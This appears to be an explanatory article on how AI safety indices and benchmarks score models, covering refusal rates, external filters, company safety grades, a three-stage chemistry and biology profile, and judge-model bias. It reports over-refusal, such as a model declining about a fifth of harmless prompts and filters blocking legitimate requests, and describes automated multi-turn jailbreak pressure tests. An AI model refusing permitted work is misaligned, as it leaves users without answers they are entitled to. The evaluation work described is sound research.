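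The refusal rate on harmless prompts often changes how a result looks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13.0, but it refused 21.1% of the harmless prompts. Claude 4 Opus, with extended thinking, had a risk score of 24.8 and refused only 1.9%. A biology teacher might reasonably prefer Claude 4 Opus, while a company that runs a public chatbot might prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Neither FORTRESS score measures how much harm a model could do without its safeguards. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's risk score was 13.4 ± 1.4, statistically indistinguishable from that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but an attacker who found a reliable jailbreak would gain far more from Astra. A very weak model that tried to answer every request could even look ideal, because it would refuse nothing and its answers would be useless, so it would score close to zero on both measures.

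Filters cause another problem. Scale AI counts a blocked harmful prompt as zero harm, but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A filter that blocked everything would therefore earn a perfect score on both measures. Or suppose a model has a risk score of 30 and refuses 5% of harmless prompts. Its developer adds a filter that blocks 60% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones, at random. The risk score falls to 12 and the over-refusal score falls to 4%, although users now get no answer to 24% of their harmless prompts.

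Refusal scores can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 398 dangerous biology prompts that models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that they should answer. SecureBio tested 52 models and scored the two sets separately. The share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. On the harmless set, many models answered everything and the lowest score was 75%, so the models differed mainly in how they handled the dangerous prompts.

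In the three months SecureBio spent finishing the paper, refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter to its API, without hurting performance on harmless prompts. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous prompts. An index that combines a capability score from March with a refusal score from June may describe a product that was never available. The dates matter more for refusal scores than for capability scores, because a developer can change a filter overnight without retraining the model.

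FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ranks models' safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, rather than individual models, on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades in the domains they know about, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the domain scores. In July 2026, Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, OpenAI had 2.28, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

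Dangerous-capability evaluations fall under the Risk Assessment domain, whose indicators include whether a company runs such tests, how openly it describes its elicitation, whether it conducts uplift trials, and whether outsiders check the results. An earlier evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), shows the kind of information reviewers receive. For GPT-5, it lists the biological tests OpenAI ran and notes that the final rounds used the version of the model that OpenAI released.

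A company can therefore earn credit for running a test well, whatever the test finds. A developer that discovers a serious danger and reports it in detail scores higher than one that never looked. This is a sensible way to grade testing practice, because marking companies down for alarming results would encourage them to test less. But the grades don't measure how dangerous the models are. OpenAI scored far higher than Mistral, though its models are probably also far more capable of carrying out a cyberattack.

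The overall grade mixes testing practice with model behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks count towards a separate domain, Current Harms, which also covers other safety benchmarks, user privacy, safety incidents and military use. Alibaba Cloud got an F for Risk Assessment and a C− for Current Harms, where reviewers thought its benchmark results were better than expected. Its overall score of 0.87 includes both grades, along with those for whistleblowing, transparency and planning for extreme risks.

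Because the overall grade combines so many indicators, each one has little effect on it. If the reviewers weighted the six Risk Assessment indicators equally, dangerous-capability evaluations would make up one thirty-sixth of the grade. A company that went from an F to an A on that indicator would raise its overall grade by only 0.11 points.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information, which makes it hard to tell a company that tests badly from one that publishes little. Reviewers complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly. One raised the problem of safetywashing, since the companies' products differ only marginally on the largest risks. None of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on its flagship model in the index.

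Mistral objected to the whole approach. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open-source efforts, because businesses that use Mistral's open-weight models can build in the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about responsible businesses, which may well add better controls than a developer could design for everyone, but it doesn't apply to somebody who downloads the weights to avoid controls.

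### Knowledge, defence and harm kept apart

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, give each model a profile instead of a total. They tested 12 commercial models, released between March 2023 and August 2026, on chemistry and biology. They define dangerous capability more broadly than most evaluators do, as how far a model can take an outside user towards misuse, so their definition includes the model's safeguards. They measure three stages:

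- Knowledge: 3,773 multiple-choice questions, most of them on ordinary science.
- Defence: 298 scenarios in which another AI model presses the target for harmful information over five rounds, changing its approach according to the replies. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.
- Harm: 200 open-ended questions, which produce two numbers. One is the share of questions that get no answer, and the other is how usable the answers are to somebody planning harm, from 0 to 100.

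For the knowledge stage, they use the item response curve with an allowance for guessing, where θ is again the model's ability and b the question's difficulty:

P = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(θ − b).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% in the version without guessing. Only 304 of the questions concern specific hazards. The models' ranking on those questions had a correlation of 0.93 with their ranking on the full set, so here too, knowledge of hazards closely followed knowledge of science.

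The three stages agreed much less with each other. The rank correlation was 0.557 between knowledge and defence, 0.469 between knowledge and the severity of answers, and 0.326 between defence and severity. With only 12 models, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for knowledge and defence runs from 0.02 to 0.88, and the other two intervals include zero. Jin and colleagues therefore call the stages non-redundant but don't claim they are independent.

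Comparing individual models shows the value of a profile more clearly than the correlations do. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but their defence scores, which measure resistance to pressure, were 89.9 and 60.2. Predicting one model's defence score from the other's because their knowledge scores match would give an error of about 30 points.

Jin and colleagues also calculate a combined figure, which they keep out of the profile:

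expected harm = (1 − share of questions without an answer) × severity of the answers.

This is similar to multiplying ability by the share of requests not refused, and the results depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Some models declined in writing, while others returned an empty reply, probably because a filter outside the model had removed the answer. The last column below counts only written refusals, on the assumption that the missing replies would have been as severe as the rest.

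| Model | Biology questions right | Defence | Questions without an answer | Severity of answers | Expected harm | Expected harm, visible refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 84.6% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 | 77.2 |

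GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V4-Pro have nearly the same expected harm for different reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered everything, while DeepSeek V4-Pro answered less often but gave more usable information when it did. Better filters would immediately help with GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to refuse, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's knowledge would remain in weights that anybody can download.

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest expected harm of the four when empty replies count as safe, and the highest when they don't. The first figure describes what ordinary customers received, and the second is a rough guess at what they would get with the filter off. That guess could be too high, because the model might have refused some of those questions itself, or too low, if the filter removed the worst answers.

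Filters may also have affected the knowledge scores, because Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a wrong answer. Opus 4.8 got 78.4% of the biology questions right, while the much older DeepSeek-V3 got 81.8%. Blocked replies might explain part of the gap. If so, the profile doesn't fully separate knowledge from safeguards, and a score corrected for refusals would help.

An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored defence and harm. Three human experts scored 50 conversations and 50 answers for comparison. The judge ranked them similarly to the experts, with correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm, but its scores were on average 23.8 points higher for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. A higher score means better defence on one scale and more harm on the other, so the judge rated the models as better defended, and their answers as more harmful, than the experts did.

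Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct this, because the size of the bias varies. In the defence test, the judge scored about 17 points higher than the experts on conversations it classed as safe and 40 points higher on those it classed as unsafe, so the gap was largest where the defence had failed. It also rated the harmfulness of answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than other AI judges did, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families. The severity scores of all 12 models span only 8.6 points, so a bias of this size could change much of the ranking. Jin and colleagues use the scores only to rank the models, but even the ranking is doubtful for models with similar severity scores.

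### One number or a profile

The indices differ most in what happens to a model's result when it becomes more capable of harm and nothing else changes.

| Publisher and index | What it combines | Effect of greater hazardous ability | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, Risk Index | Six tests, mostly of behaviour | Little, if the model refuses | Lower |
| Concordia AI, Risk Index | Capability and safety in each domain | Raises the risk | Lower |
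| Scale AI, FORTRESS | Harmful answers, with needless refusals shown beside them | Raises the risk only through answers the model gives | Lower |
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Companies' practices and their models' behaviour | No direct effect | Higher |
| Jin and colleagues, FUSE | Nothing; three stages stay separate | Raises the knowledge score | Depends on the stage |

A single number helps a company choose which model to buy. If the index doesn't weigh ability against refusals, the buyer will have to, and will probably do it less carefully. A profile of separate scores also makes selective quotation easy. Anthropic could truthfully report that Opus 4.8 tied for the best defence score in FUSE, while a competitor could report that the same model gave the most usable harmful answers of the 12.

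Jin and colleagues argue that adding up their scores would be meaningless because the scores are in different units. A statistician can get around this by rescaling every column to the same spread, as Ren and colleagues did with their capability benchmarks. The harder problem is deciding how many points of refusal make up for a point of hazardous ability, which rescaling doesn't settle. The answer depends on who can access the model and how persistent they are, so the same scoring formula can't suit both a hosted chatbot and a model with public weights.

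Averaging is easier to justify when the tests measure the same kind of thing. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines only tests of biological ability, so a higher value means a more capable model, and averaging reduces the effect of a few unlucky questions. Averaging behaviour tests is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues audited agent-safety benchmarks and found that some of them barely agree on which models are safe. If honesty and resistance to jailbreaks vary independently, their average doesn't estimate any single property of the model.

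Decisions don't always need an average either. A regulator could require any model that scores above 50 on hazardous ability to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests and to keep its weights private. Model A, with an ability of 80 and a refusal rate of 90%, would fail. Model B would pass because its ability is only 40, but it would have to meet the stricter rules if an upgrade took it past 50. Developers use capability thresholds in a similar way, and the approach prevents a high refusal rate from masking a rise in ability. However, a model scoring 49 would escape the extra rules entirely, so the regulator would need a safety margin and regular retests.

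Publishers that still want a single ranking can show how much it depends on the weights they chose. For A and B, it would be enough to state that B ranks as safer unless refusal counts for more than 57% of the total. With a hundred models, a publisher could recalculate the ranking with many different weights and print each model's best and worst position. A model's rank depends much more on the weights if it ranges from third to sixtieth than if it ranges from third to sixth.
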